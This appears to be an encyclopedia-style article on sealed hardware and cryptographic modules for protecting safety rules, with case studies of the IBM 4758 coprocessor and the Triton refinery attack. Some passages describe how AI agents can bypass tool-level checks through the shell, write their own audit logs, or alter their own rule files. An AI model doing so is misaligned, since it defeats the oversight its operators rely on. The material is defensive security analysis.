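# Tamper-evident and cryptographically sealed modules for protecting AI safety rules

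## What a seal protects, and how software is sealed

A sealed module is hardware or software that blocks unauthorized changes to its contents or makes them detectable. Banks use sealed modules to store cryptographic keys, and phone makers use them to stop altered operating systems from starting. In 2025 and 2026, several groups proposed or built sealed modules to hold the rules that keep an AI system, or a machine it controls, within safe limits.

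Such rules are usually plain software. Take a delivery vehicle that must never exceed 30 km/h. Its computer holds a small file:

```
version: 7
max_speed_kmh: 30
```

A control program reads a speed limit of 30 from a file and cuts the motor's power when the wheels turn too fast. Anyone who can write to the file can replace 30 with 80, and the program will then enforce 80. The same is true of a list of commands that an AI agent may not run, and of the prompt, the written instructions that a developer places ahead of every user's request. All of these are text stored on a machine, so anyone who controls the machine can change them.

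### Resistance, evidence and response

The vocabulary for this kind of protection comes from physical security. Weingart's *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*, a survey written at IBM in 2000, sorts devices by what happens when someone tries to open them.

*Tamper-resistant* protection is hard to open. Weingart's example is the cash machine in its thick steel case, though he notes that thieves had begun dragging whole machines away with tow chains. With resistance alone, the owner may also never learn of a break-in if a careful thief puts everything back. *Tamper-evident* protection doesn't prevent opening, but opening it leaves a mark, such as white paint that bleeds red when scratched. The mark helps only if someone looks for it, so Weingart requires regular audits. *Tamper-responsive* protection detects the opening and reacts. For example, an unguarded device can erase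 its secret keys.

### Hashes and signatures

For files, the basic tool is the hash, a short fingerprint that a fixed formula computes from the contents. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any length into 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash. Change the 3 in the speed limit to an 8 and roughly half of those bits flip, with no visible relation to the old value. Nobody knows a better way to find a different file with the same hash than to keep trying files, and that would take on the order of 2^256 attempts. (Someone who may choose both files in advance needs only about 2^128, which is still out of reach.)

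A hash on its own catches accidents. It does little against an attacker, because an intruder who can write 80 into the speed file can also compute the new hash and overwrite the stored one. A digital signature closes that gap. The manufacturer keeps a private key secret and builds the matching public key into every vehicle. To approve a file, it computes

signature = Sign(private key, hash(file))

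and ships the signature with the file. The vehicle computes the hash of whatever file it has received and runs

Verify(public key, hash(file), signature)

which returns "true" only if the private key produced that signature for that hash. Now the change from 30 to 80 fails. The altered file has a new hash, the old signature does not match it, and the intruder cannot make a new one. Having the public key is no help, since it can check signatures and cannot produce them.

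Real devices add a layer called a manifest, a short description of a software update that includes the hash of the software. *RFC 9124*, published in 2022 by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, sets out what a secure update for small networked devices has to contain. Under this standard, the manufacturer signs the manifest, so one signature covers both the description and the software. A signed file of this kind is an update channel, the authorised way to change what a sealed module holds. If the manufacturer wants a limit of 25 next year, it signs a new file.

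### The program that does the checking

All this depends on a program in the vehicle that runs the check. That program is also a file, so an intruder who cannot forge a signature can try to delete the check or replace the public key.

*Secure boot* deals with this with a chain of checks. When the power comes on, the processor first runs a small program from read-only memory. This program verifies the signature on the bootloader, the software that loads the operating system, and starts it only if the signature is valid. The bootloader does the same for the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel then checks the control program, and the control program checks the speed file. The chain begins with the root of trust, which here is the read-only program and the public key stored beside it. Nothing checks the root of trust, so if it leaves the factory with a fault, every later check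 inherits the fault.

The IETF describes an attacker who waits until a device has verified a file, then replaces the file before the device uses it. The usual remedy is to copy the file into memory that no other program can write to, check the copy, and use only that copy.

### An old file with a valid signature

Suppose the manufacturer signed version 6 of the speed file, which set the limit at 80 for a week of trials on a closed track, and later signed version 7, which lowered it to 30. An intruder who kept a copy of version 6 can put it in place of version 7 without forging anything. The vehicle computes the file's hash, finds that the signature matches, and applies the limit of 80. The check has worked correctly, because a matching signature shows only that the manufacturer once approved the file, not that it still does.

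*Rollback protection* stops this replay with a version counter. The vehicle keeps the highest version number it has accepted in storage that can only count upwards, such as a row of fuses that the chip burns one at a time. Once version 7 is installed, the counter stands at 7, and the vehicle rejects version 6 even though its signature is valid. Relabelling the old file as version 8 also fails, because the manufacturer's signature covers the version number. The IETF requires a rising sequence number in every manifest.

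A machine that misses updates can still accept an outdated version. If a vehicle has been in storage since version 5, its counter is still at 5, so it will accept version 6 even if a later version has replaced it. The IETF's main remedy is an expiry date inside the signed file. This helps only if the vehicle has a clock that the attacker cannot set back. Where the user is the suspected attacker, the IETF suggests confirming the time with a trusted online server. Expiry dates are also awkward for safety rules, because somebody has to decide what the vehicle does after its speed limit expires. For products that will get no more updates, the IETF advises leaving the expiry date off the last version.

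### Enclaves and attestation

Secure boot controls which programs start, but it does not protect a running control program from the operating system underneath it. An intruder who takes over the kernel can rewrite the limit in memory after the file has passed its check. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection for AI agents, makes the broader point that filters, guards and sandboxes that exist only as software can be bypassed by someone with enough privilege below them, such as the operator of a cloud machine.

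An *enclave*, or trusted execution environment, is an area that the processor itself isolates from the rest of the machine. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a guide from the American research organisation RAND, explains that the hardware encrypts the enclave's data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. The protection is meant to hold even when an attacker has taken over the operating system.

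Products differ in how much they enclose. Forough and colleagues put Intel's SGX at the narrow end, with an enclave around selected parts of an application. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP enclose a whole virtual machine, so a company can move an existing service inside largely unchanged, but more of the enclosed code then has to be correct. Arm's TrustZone is common in phones and other small devices. Nvidia's H100 extends protection to the graphics processor's memory, which holds an AI model's data while the model runs.

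A remote party still needs a way to know what code an enclave is running. When an enclave loads code, the hardware takes a *measurement*, which is a hash of that code. *Attestation* is the measurement signed with a key that the hardware holds. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), the IETF's general architecture for attestation, divides the work among three roles. The attester produces the evidence, a verifier compares it with reference values, and a relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision. The vehicle's owner could, for example, release delivery orders only to vehicles whose measurement matches the approved control program. Each request should include a fresh random number for the hardware to sign along with the measurement. Otherwise, an intruder could replay an earlier valid attestation, as with the old speed file.

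Measurement also works at start-up. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, a program in read-only memory measures the bootloader and the bootloader measures the kernel, each before the next layer starts. Secure boot follows the same order but stops an altered kernel from running, whereas measurement lets it run and leaves a record that the altered kernel should be unable to edit. In Weingart's terms, secure boot is closer to resistance and measurement is closer to evidence. His warning about evidence therefore applies to measurement too, which protects nobody unless a verifier checks the result.

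A matching measurement in an attestation identifies the code but does not show whether the code does its job. Birkholz and colleagues write of systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'". An ordinary attestation also covers only the code as loaded, so showing that the code produced a particular response requires additional mechanisms. The signature is trustworthy only if the hardware's key stays secret, and researchers have extracted such keys and used them to forge attestations.

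### The reference monitor

The usual standard for judging a mechanism of this sort is older than any of these products. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it hired James Anderson's company to study what that would take. Anderson sat on the study's panel of specialists, which E. L. Glaser of Case Western Reserve University chaired, and wrote its report. The panel worried less about burglars than about a user with legitimate access who writes a program to disable the controls. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, built the answer around a *reference monitor*, a component that compares every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program with a list of what the user may do. He set three requirements:

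- The mechanism must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

An enforcement module for an AI system is intended to be a reference monitor in this sense, though it may not fully qualify. The module sits outside the model, checks each command or output, and passes, changes or blocks it.

Sealing protects a program from tampering but provides neither of the other two properties. The speed program can run in a flawless enclave, with its file signed and its counter correct, and the vehicle can still do 80 if the motor also takes commands from a service port that bypasses the program. Anderson found this kind of fault in a commercial system, the HIS 635 computer with the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs had to use the operating system for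 input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement switched off.

The operating system was too large to treat as part of the monitor, an option Anderson considers. GCOS III and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for a complete check. His general rule was that any program exempt from the check counts as part of the security mechanism, so it must also be tamper-proof and small. This strict rule tends to make the real monitor much larger than the sealed box.

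AI agents have the same problem. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared coding agents with operating systems, mechanism by mechanism. They found that access checks were inside individual tools, so an agent whose file tool blocks a write can make the same write through the command line. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which concerns binding commitments by AI agents, states that mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act, a condition these designs fail to meet. Whether a design meets it depends on how the module is connected to the rest of the system.

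Attestation can partly help with the wiring. Birkholz and colleagues describe dangerous physical equipment that accepts commands only from a device whose attestation satisfies the operator's policy. A motor built this way would reject commands from the service port. But the motor's check would then need a seal too, and it must have no back door.

As for size, a signature on a faulty program preserves the fault. Nor do failed attacks show that a program is sound. The "tiger teams" of Anderson's time, whom system owners asked to break in, could reveal flaws, but if a team failed, Anderson thought that the security of the system was simply unknown. (He added that no known team had failed yet.)

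A reference monitor also doesn't check whether the rule is a good one. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a paper on approvals for high-risk AI actions, notes that the concept leaves the choice of policy open. If a manager signs a file with 80 in it, the seal protects that value even if 80 is the wrong number.

Sealing therefore does less than its advocates sometimes suggest, but it is still needed. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) adopts the standard threat model for a monitor over an agent's tool calls, which assumes that the attacker cannot bypass the monitor, disable it, or modify its policy. Sealing can give people some grounds for the last two assumptions.

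### Who might do the tampering

How much a seal is worth depends a great deal on who is trying to get round it.

A remote intruder reaches the machine over a network and can change files but not circuits. Signatures, secure boot and version counters work best against this kind of attack, and the IETF's threat model for updates excludes physical access. A capable intruder may do better to attack the manufacturer. Someone who breaks into an internet-connected signing server can have it sign anything, even if the private key never leaves protected hardware. Altering the file on a developer's computer before it is signed works just as well.

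A machine's owner has physical access to it and can spend as long as they like attacking it. *Tamper Resistance*, a paper on attacks against security hardware, gives pay-TV cards and prepayment meter tokens as examples, and notes that such an attacker often has many copies to work on. For an AI model in a data centre, the owner is the cloud company, or the AI developer if it runs its own machines.

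There is also a question of whether the owner or the manufacturer has the right to change a device. The IETF counts it as a threat when anyone other than the owner, or an operator working for the owner, changes how a device behaves without approval. One of its examples is a manufacturer whose update removes a feature that somebody was using for safety. With the sealed speed limit, the roles are reversed, and the owner is the suspect while the manufacturer is the authority. The cryptography is the same in both cases, so it does not determine whether the owner or the manufacturer should hold the key.

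An authorised insider already has a way in. *Tamper Resistance* describes a Visa security module that a service engineer could defeat in two visits, disabling its protection on the first and extracting the keys on the second. Banks did not consider this a problem because they kept the modules under observation in a computer room and closely controlled service visits. An insider with signing authority is harder to deal with. Their file passes every check because it meets the module's criterion for an authorised change, and the IETF concedes that little defence remains once a trusted signer distributes an attacker's software. A company can constrain signers by requiring several people to sign and by logging what they signed, but a module can enforce the requirement for several signatures only if its designers built in a rule for it.

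The AI system itself might also try to change a rule, either because an attacker's text has hijacked it or because the rule keeps it from completing a task. What it can do depends on its permissions, which are often broad. Li and colleagues found that coding agents run by default with the full authority of the user who starts them, and that they write their own audit logs. Such an agent has roughly the owner's powers over software, but not the owner's ability to work on the hardware. If the user can edit the speed file, the agent can too. A signature makes the edit useless as long as the agent can't reach the signing key or the checking program, but an agent with access to the company's signing server is in the same position as the insider. Rules in a prompt have no such protection, and Li and colleagues judge that they meet none of Anderson's requirements.

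### Three questions for any sealed module

Evaluating a sealed module requires knowing what is sealed, who can change it, and what lies outside the seal. In the vehicle, the seal covers two lines of text, the software that enforces them, and a counter. In practice, anyone who can get the manufacturer's key to sign a file can change the limit, including someone who has broken into the signing server. The service port and the wheel sensor are outside the seal, and a sensor that reports 25 km/h when the vehicle is doing 60 defeats the limit without touching the file. The decision that 30 km/h was a safe speed is also outside the seal.

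## The IBM 4758 sealed coprocessor

The IBM 4758 is a small computer on a card that plugs into a server. IBM put it on sale in August 1997, and banks became its main buyers because it could hold the keys used for cash machines and PINs. Its designers intended it for more general use. *Building a high-performance, programmable secure coprocessor* (Smith and Weingart, 1999) describes a computer meant to run any program correctly while in the hands of someone who wants to subvert it. One example in the paper is an electronic wallet. The card stores a balance, two cards can pay each other, and the person holding a card would gain by raising its balance. The owner of a vehicle with a sealed speed limit has a similar motive to tamper with it and just as much time to try.

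### The enclosure

Smith and Weingart did not trust tamper evidence on its own because they feared that a skilled attacker could open a card, alter it and reassemble it well enough to fool trained analysts. The customer who unpacks the card can't do the forensic analysis, and may be the attacker. The manufacturer has the skill but may not want to be liable for a wrong verdict. The card itself therefore has to detect when it is opened and react immediately.

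*Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* (2001), a set of web pages by Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge, describes how earlier devices failed. The first bank security modules were metal boxes that erased their keys by cutting the power when someone lifted the lid. The obvious attack was to drill through the lid. Makers later cast the electronics in epoxy resin, but an attacker with a knife could scrape it away and attach a probe in a few minutes. An IBM prototype of the 1980s had fine wire wound around the device under the resin, so cutting into the resin broke the wire and erased the keys.

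In the 4758, a flexible sheet replaces the wire. The sheet carries four overlapping zigzag patterns of conducting material, and IBM folds it around the electronics like gift wrap. The only cable exits between the folds, because an ordinary connector would need a hole in the sheet. IBM then embeds the package in a resin that is physically and chemically very similar to the conductors, so an attacker has trouble finding a conductor and can hardly remove the resin without damaging one. A circuit monitors the patterns for breaks, short circuits and changes in conductivity. The wrapping also traps heat, which limited the processor's speed and is a harder problem for enclosures large enough to hold AI chips.

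The keys sit in a small memory that loses its contents when the power goes. A battery supplies this memory and the sensing circuit while the server is off, so the protection also works in a warehouse. When the circuit detects a breach, it does three things:

1. It connects the memory's power supply to ground, which empties the memory almost immediately.
2. It cuts off the memory's data and address lines, so that no current can get in through them and preserve the contents.
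3. It holds the rest of the card in reset, so that the processor cannot run.

The coprocessor erases its keys without using software, because an attacker might disable the processor before a program could finish overwriting them.

The attacker can also try to defeat the erasure. Memory chips colder than about −20 °C keep their contents for many minutes without power, long enough for the attacker to cut through the wrapping. X-rays have a similar effect, and a value that stays in one place for years can leave a trace in the chip. The card therefore erases its keys if it gets too cold or detects radiation, and its software regularly inverts the stored bits to prevent such traces. The card also treats excessive voltage and extreme heat as tampering.

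These sensors can't distinguish an attack from an accident. A card loses its keys if it freezes in the post or if someone changes its battery clumsily. Smith and Weingart designed a way to revive such cards, but once the secrets are gone, no reliable test can distinguish an undamaged card from one that an attacker has rebuilt. IBM's product team decided not to offer revival.

Erasing the keys protects only what depends on them. Programs sit in flash memory, which the card can't reliably wipe in time, so any confidential data there must be encrypted under a key from the battery-backed memory. In *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor*, Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues (2001) point out that a damaged card might still run the same application, although it could no longer prove its identity. That is good enough for a bank, where a thief wants the keys, but less helpful for a rule such as a speed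 limit of 30. The limit isn't secret, so an attacker who destroys the keys loses nothing he needs, unless the motor rejects commands that lack the card's signature.

### What the FIPS levels require

FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, has four levels. Level 1 requires no special physical protection. *The FIPS 140-3 Deadline*, a guide from the security vendor Keyfactor, summarises the other three. Level 2 adds tamper evidence, and operators must log in to a role. Level 3 adds tamper detection and response, and operators must identify themselves as individuals. Level 4 adds physical protection against advanced attacks, and the module must detect penetration from any direction and guard against abnormal voltages and temperatures.

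Level 4 also requires formal methods, meaning mathematical descriptions of the design. IBM's team wrote a formal model of the card, described in Smith and Austel's *Trusting Trusted Hardware*, and used a computer to check that the modelled system kept its security properties. In November 1998 the 4758 became the first device to earn a Level 4 certificate. IBM later sold a version with weaker tamper detection, the Model 13, which IBM's security policy for the card lists at Level 3.

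The newer version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, keeps the four levels but follows an international standard. Encryption Consulting, another vendor, notes that it adds tests at the higher levels for non-invasive attacks, which leave the enclosure intact and may, for example, measure how much power the module draws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the certification programme with Canada, set 21 September 2026 as the last day that certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 stay active. NIST then moves them to a historical list, and government agencies may use the modules only in existing systems.

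The deadline applies to IBM's recent cards, the 4769 and the 4770. Both had Level 4 certificates under FIPS 140-2, and IBM does not appear to have a FIPS 140-3 certificate for the 4770 yet. The cards are no less secure than they were in August, but a US agency buying new equipment is not supposed to choose them based on the old certificates.

### Who may change the software

The 4758's software is divided into layers. Each layer has an owner outside the card, a company or person who holds that layer's private key.

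- Layer 0 is a small loader in read-only memory, which nobody can rewrite.
- Layer 1 is a larger loader that checks signatures and installs everything else, including new versions of itself. IBM owns both loaders.
- Layer 2 is the operating system.
- Layer 3 is the application.

Cards leave the factory with only the loaders on them. Suppose a vehicle manufacturer wants to run its speed program on a card that already has IBM's operating system. The installation works like this:

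1. IBM, as owner of layer 2, signs a command that gives layer 3 to the manufacturer. It also signs a certificate for the manufacturer's public key.
2. The manufacturer signs its program and attaches the certificate.
3. The card checks the certificate against the public key stored in layer 2, and then checks the program's signature against the key in the certificate. If both are valid, it installs the program and stores the manufacturer's key beside it.
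4. For every later version, the card checks the manufacturer's signature against the stored key, and IBM has no part in the update.

Smith and Weingart call the first installation an *emergency load*, because the same procedure repairs a layer whose contents have become unreliable. Later updates are *ordinary loads*. An owner can restrict a load to certain cards, such as those running version 3 or later of the operating system.

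The operating system can read everything the manufacturer's application stores, so the operating system's owner could sign a malicious version that copies the manufacturer's keys. The card allows such an update but first erases the application's secrets, unless the manufacturer has agreed to the change. When the manufacturer loads its application, it chooses for each rewritable layer below whether to trust all updates, none, or only those it countersigns.

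| Event | Signature needed | Application's secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary load of the application | Application's owner | Kept |
| Emergency load of the application | Application's owner, plus a certificate from the operating system's owner | Erased |
| Ordinary load of the operating system | Operating system's owner | Kept only if the application's owner trusts the update |
| Emergency load of the operating system | Operating system's owner, plus a certificate from IBM | Erased |
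| Physical tampering | None | Erased |

The loader already on the card does the erasing, so a malicious new loader cannot skip it. Dyer and colleagues recall that several developers asked why the card had so many options when only one was clearly necessary, but each developer named a different option.

An emergency load erases secrets because the certificate might be false. The operating system's owner could, through malice or error, certify a stranger's key as the manufacturer's. The stranger could then install a program but would find no keys to steal. That is enough to protect a wallet but not a speed limit, since the stranger's program could allow 80 km/h. The vehicle's limit would hold only if the motor required a signature made with the erased keys. The layer rules therefore protect the manufacturer's secrets from IBM better than they preserve the manufacturer's speed limit.

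### When the code on the card is faulty

Smith and Weingart assumed that any rewritable software on the card might behave arbitrarily badly. If someone finds a fault in the operating system that gives an ordinary program full control, IBM sends out a corrected version, and each card returns a receipt signed with its private key. But a program that had already used the fault could have read that key and could now sign false receipts.

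The card deals with this through a separate microcontroller between the processor and the memory. The microcontroller holds a number that each layer raises before starting the next. Once the number is above 1, the memory that holds the loaders' keys is inaccessible, and the stored programs are read-only. Only a reset of the whole card lowers the number. The reset returns it to 0 and forces the processor to start again from the read-only loader.

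The designers had considered letting trusted code unlock the memory with a password, but doubted they could hide the password from hostile software. With the counter, even an intruder who controls the operating system can't read the loader's keys or rewrite the programs. The intruder can still do a lot of harm to running programs. Dyer and colleagues concede that the design can't repair a corrupted program while it runs, so the application's own secrets stay exposed at least until a reset.

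### Proving what the card runs

The 4758 had a form of attestation, which IBM called outbound authentication, years before the enclaves in today's processors. In the factory, each card generated a key pair inside the enclosure, and IBM signed a certificate for the public key. The private key never left the card. Whenever IBM's layer 1 loader changed, the card generated a new pair, used the old private key to sign a certificate for the new public key, and then deleted the old private key. The certificate named the versions of the software involved.

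Smith and Weingart designed the same procedure for the operating system and the application but had built it only for the loader. Dyer and colleagues report that the second model extended it to all the layers. A bank that receives a signed message can follow the certificates from IBM's down to the key that signed it and see which software could have used that key. The certificates also cover earlier software, so if someone installs a malicious loader for a day and then replaces it, the bank can still see that it was there. An ordinary attestation shows only the code that is loaded now.

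A valid signature shows that the message came from the named program on an untampered card, provided that the program has not disclosed its key. IBM states this limit in the card's security policy.

Outsiders used the card as its designers had hoped. Hal Finney ran RPOW, a digital token system, on a 4758 so that users could check the server's program without having to trust him. In his documentation, hosted by the Nakamoto Institute, he praises the "careful thought" behind the certificate chain. In the mailing-list post *Secure peripheral cards*, Smith (2002) regretted that IBM was selling the device mainly as a cryptographic accelerator.

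IBM remains the root of trust, so a customer has to believe that its factory certified only genuine cards and installed the advertised loader. Smith and Weingart suggest that a suspicious customer cut open a sample of cards to inspect them, and have the others generate new keys after delivery. Few customers would cut open cards that cost about $4,000 each.

### Keys through the front door

Most banks that bought a 4758 ran IBM's Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA) on it, an application that came free with the card. A bank's server sent CCA a command, for example to encrypt a message under a particular key, and got back the result without seeing the key. CCA was supposed to require two or more people for the most sensitive operations.

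In November 2001, Bond and Clayton published a way for a single insider to extract the keys. The insider needed about 20 minutes with the card, permission to combine parts of keys, a standard $995 circuit board and about two days of computing. The software let one person alter a key that several people were meant to enter jointly. It also released strong keys encrypted under much weaker ones, which the circuit board could find by trying every possibility.

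The card was designed to accept each command in the attack, so the mesh and the sensors had nothing to detect. Clayton and Bond (2003) describe running the attack in a simulated bank, targeting a key that turns account numbers into PINs. One such key covers tens of thousands of accounts.

The hardware and loaders had passed Level 4 certification and the operating system Level 3, but Bond and Clayton point out that nobody had validated CCA, the faulty part. They thought that IBM's marketing hid this, and that only a very knowledgeable buyer would understand which parts the certificate covered. The card's hardware designers disliked the media coverage because their work had held up, and Bond and Clayton agreed that it had.

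IBM had known of this type of attack for almost a year, according to Bond and Clayton. In a public statement, which they reproduce, IBM called the method "infeasible in realistic system implementations", arguing that a well-run bank would not let an insider run programs of his choice and take the results away. IBM also said the card's certification was unaffected, and advised customers to disable the command for importing key parts.

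The first argument is weak. A two-person rule exists because one of the two may be dishonest, and IBM was relying on the bank's procedures to do a job that the module was supposed to do. The second argument is correct, but it shows how little assurance the certificate gave about the software that banks actually used.

IBM released a new version of CCA in February 2002. The person who verifies a key can no longer modify it, and the software blocks the export of strong keys under weak ones. IBM added settings that turn these fixes off, for customers who wanted the new version for other reasons. Later that month, Todd Arnold of IBM wrote on a security mailing list that nobody had reported an attack by this method. That is only mildly reassuring, because Bond and Clayton had warned that a theft would leave no evidence on the card.

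The update channel was useful here because it let banks repair the application without replacing the card. But the case also shows that a perfect enclosure can't make up for a bad set of commands. If the sealed speed program accepts a "towing mode" command that suspends the limit, a driver who can send it doesn't need to break the seal. Likewise, an AI agent that can call a sealed keystore but never read the keys could still misuse them if the commands allow it.

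### The successors

IBM has kept the basic design through several generations of cards, which still do much the same work. Kisley (2023) reports in *PCI-HSM v4.0 certification for CEX8S/4770 on IBM Z16* that the payment card industry's standards council approved the 4770, running CCA on an IBM z16 mainframe, for handling PINs.

The known faults are still in CCA. In February 2026, IBM disclosed that an attacker could run commands with elevated privileges through CCA on the 4769 and 4770 without logging in. IBM rated the fault 9.8 out of 10 for severity, offered no workaround and told customers to install new firmware. The affected cards were in Power and x86 servers. IBM did not say whether an attacker could have taken keys. A year earlier, OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-41760* (2025) listed a much smaller problem in CCA, where the timing of certain operations could reveal sensitive information.

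The 4758's record against physical attack is better. In 2001 Bond and Clayton knew of no successful physical attack on it. Smith and Weingart had tried to break their own card and failed, and an independent laboratory then tested it for the Level 4 certificate. But none of these attempts had the budget of an intelligence agency, and an agency that succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet. As with Anderson's tiger teams, the failed attempts are weak evidence of how well the card would resist an attacker with a government's resources.

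NIST's *Certificate #4558*, for the 4770, lists "Mitigation of Other Attacks" as "N/A". Under FIPS 140-2, a manufacturer can use this entry to claim defences against attacks that the standard has no test for, such as power analysis. The card may still have such defences, but the certificate doesn't cover them. Smith and Weingart wrote that no provably tamper-proof system exists and described physical security as a race between defender and attacker. A government may not need to defeat the card's physical security if it can obtain IBM's signing key or compel IBM to sign a new loader.

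## The Triton attack on a plant's safety controller

In the summer of 2017, intruders broke into the controllers meant to shut down a Saudi refinery in an emergency and changed the software running on them. Most reports call the malware Triton, after the Triconex controllers it targeted, and others call it Trisis or HatMan. Unlike Bond and Clayton, who attacked the IBM 4758 to show that they could, the intruders attacked a working plant, and the software they changed was there to prevent explosions and gas leaks.

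### What a safety instrumented system does

A refinery's ordinary control system keeps temperatures, pressures and flows where the operators want them. A separate *safety instrumented system* monitors whether the process stays within predefined limits and puts the plant into a safe state when it doesn't, as Cisco's *How Does Triton Attack Triconex Industrial Safety Systems* explains. It can stop a machine from rotating or cut off the gas to a heater without human approval. A 2019 investigation by E&E News, an American energy news service, compares the Triconex equipment to a household circuit breaker.

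The limits are in a program that engineers write for each plant after studying its hazards. At this refinery, the controllers the intruders reached covered the burners and the sulphur recovery unit, where a failure could release toxic gas or cause an explosion.

The controller is also designed to fail safely. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report by the American industrial security company Dragos, explains that the controller's outputs can go to a known safe state if its processors fail, and sometimes even if it loses power. Destroying such a controller therefore stops the plant, whereas an attacker who destroys a 4758 may get rid of the rule. The drawback is that anyone who can disturb the controller can halt production, and Dragos thought a shutdown was the easiest and most likely result of an attack on one.

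### Three processors and a key

A Triconex controller has three processors that run the same program. They vote on the result each cycle, and if one disagrees with the other two, the controller takes it out of service. Voting protects well against a hardware fault, such as a single flipped bit, but much less against a bad program. If someone changed a speed limit in the program from 30 to 80, all three processors would vote for 80.

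A physical key switch is supposed to prevent that. According to ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), an analysis by the US government's response team for industrial systems, nobody can program the controller while the key is at RUN or REMOTE. Engineers turn it to PROGRAM to make a change. The switch therefore controls access to the controller's update channel, and its strength is that a remote intruder can't turn it.

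The key is also a much cruder control than a signature, which approves a single file. While the key is at PROGRAM, the controller accepts any program it receives. The controller model at the refinery had no second check, because the protocol that engineers used to send programs had no authentication or encryption. Owners could restrict programming to certain network addresses, but this would not stop an intruder who controlled the engineers' own computer from changing the safety rules.

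The safety program runs on top of the firmware, the controller's built-in software. ICS-CERT notes that nobody can rewrite the firmware's permanent copy. But the controller runs a working copy in ordinary memory, and that copy turned out to be changeable.

### Two shutdowns

The refinery was Petro Rabigh, on the Red Sea coast. The US indictment doesn't name it, though Hart Energy notes that earlier reports did. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), the intruders had entered the company's office network through a badly configured firewall by May 2017. They then used stolen credentials and a server that stored plant data to reach an engineering workstation connected to the safety controllers.

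Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports that some of the controllers they found there would accept new code only after somebody turned the key, while others were already in program mode during normal operation.

On 2 June the intruders put an early version of Triton on one of the open controllers. Within minutes the controller detected a fault and started an emergency shutdown. Schneider Electric, which makes the Triconex line, sent specialists who tested the controller on site and then took it to a laboratory. They found nothing very unusual. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the engineers attributed the shutdown to a mechanical failure, and the refinery restarted after a week.

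The intruders still had access and returned with a version of the malware customised for the refinery's controllers. They installed it on another controller in program mode, and within hours it had spread to more. At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, six controllers triggered a second shutdown. The engineers in the control room saw nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor.

This outage lasted ten days. Idaho National Laboratory puts the lost revenue at about $938,000, which looks low for a company with annual sales of more than $9 billion, or roughly $25 million a day.

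The second investigation looked beyond the controllers. Engineers noticed odd traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations, although the two were supposed to be isolated. Petro Rabigh called in a team from Saudi Aramco, its part-owner, and the team found the Triton files. At first nobody could rule out an insider. Petro Rabigh then hired the security company FireEye, whose Mandiant division investigated. FireEye published the first public account in December 2017.

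According to that account, quoted in CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017), some controllers "entered a failed safe state" and automatically shut the process down. Idaho National Laboratory adds that the program code on the redundant processors failed a validation check. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the anomaly to bugs in the malware.

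The safety design exposed the intruders partly by luck. Engineers had built the redundancy to catch misbehaving hardware, and the buggy malware looked enough like misbehaving hardware to be caught. Better malware might have gone unnoticed. CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), an update of the US cybersecurity agency's earlier analysis, reports that testers fixed the known bugs in part of the malware and could then run code of their choice on a controller.

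### What the intruders altered

The intruders changed the working copy of the controller's firmware, adding a hidden way to read and alter the controller's memory and run their own code. CISA found that this backdoor worked with the key in any position, including RUN. It lasted until somebody fully reset the controller. None of the investigators reports that the intruders raised a safety limit.

The intruders probably wanted control of the safety system before doing something else. In a blog post, *TRISIS Takeaways*, Dragos analyst Jimmy Wylie calls the malware a tool for maintaining access, probably for use together with an attack on the ordinary control system. He doubts that a shutdown was the only goal, since the intruders could have caused one with much less work. Nozomi Networks' *New Triton ICS Malware Is Bold and Important* reports that FireEye was moderately confident the intruders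 shut the plant down by accident while developing the ability to cause physical damage.

According to ICS-CERT, disabling a safety system does no harm by itself, because the safety system doesn't run the process. Harm occurs only if the process also goes wrong and nothing stops it, so an attacker would need a second attack to disrupt the process. CISA thought it very likely that someone had developed malware for the control system to do this, but it had not been found as of 2019.

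The US government has charged one person, Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a research institute of the Russian defence ministry. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* announced the unsealing of his indictment in March 2022. Prosecutors allege, though no court has tested the claim, that he and others designed Triton so that the refinery could run unsafely while appearing normal.

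### A weak seal or an open channel

Dragos wrote in December 2017 that Triton used no vulnerability, and that the intruders needed only a good understanding of the controllers and a key in the wrong position. About a month later, Andrew Kling of Schneider Electric told a conference in Miami that the intruders had exploited a previously unknown flaw in the controller. CISA came to the same conclusion in its analysis.

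Dragos may have missed the flaw because it had not received two of the malware's files. The two accounts are also more compatible than they seem. The attackers could load a program onto the controller without exploiting a flaw because the key was in the PROGRAM position, but they needed one to get from that program into the firmware.

If the keys had been at RUN, the intruders could not have reached the flaw. E&E News reports that they could overwrite only the controllers left in program mode, and a separate CISA advisory lists that mode among the malware's requirements. The refinery had controllers in both positions, and the intruders installed Triton on the ones in program mode, which allows a rough comparison.

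The open update channel was a more basic failure than the firmware flaw. With the keys left at PROGRAM, the intruders could have sent the controllers a new safety program with different limits by the same route the engineers used, even if the firmware had been sound.

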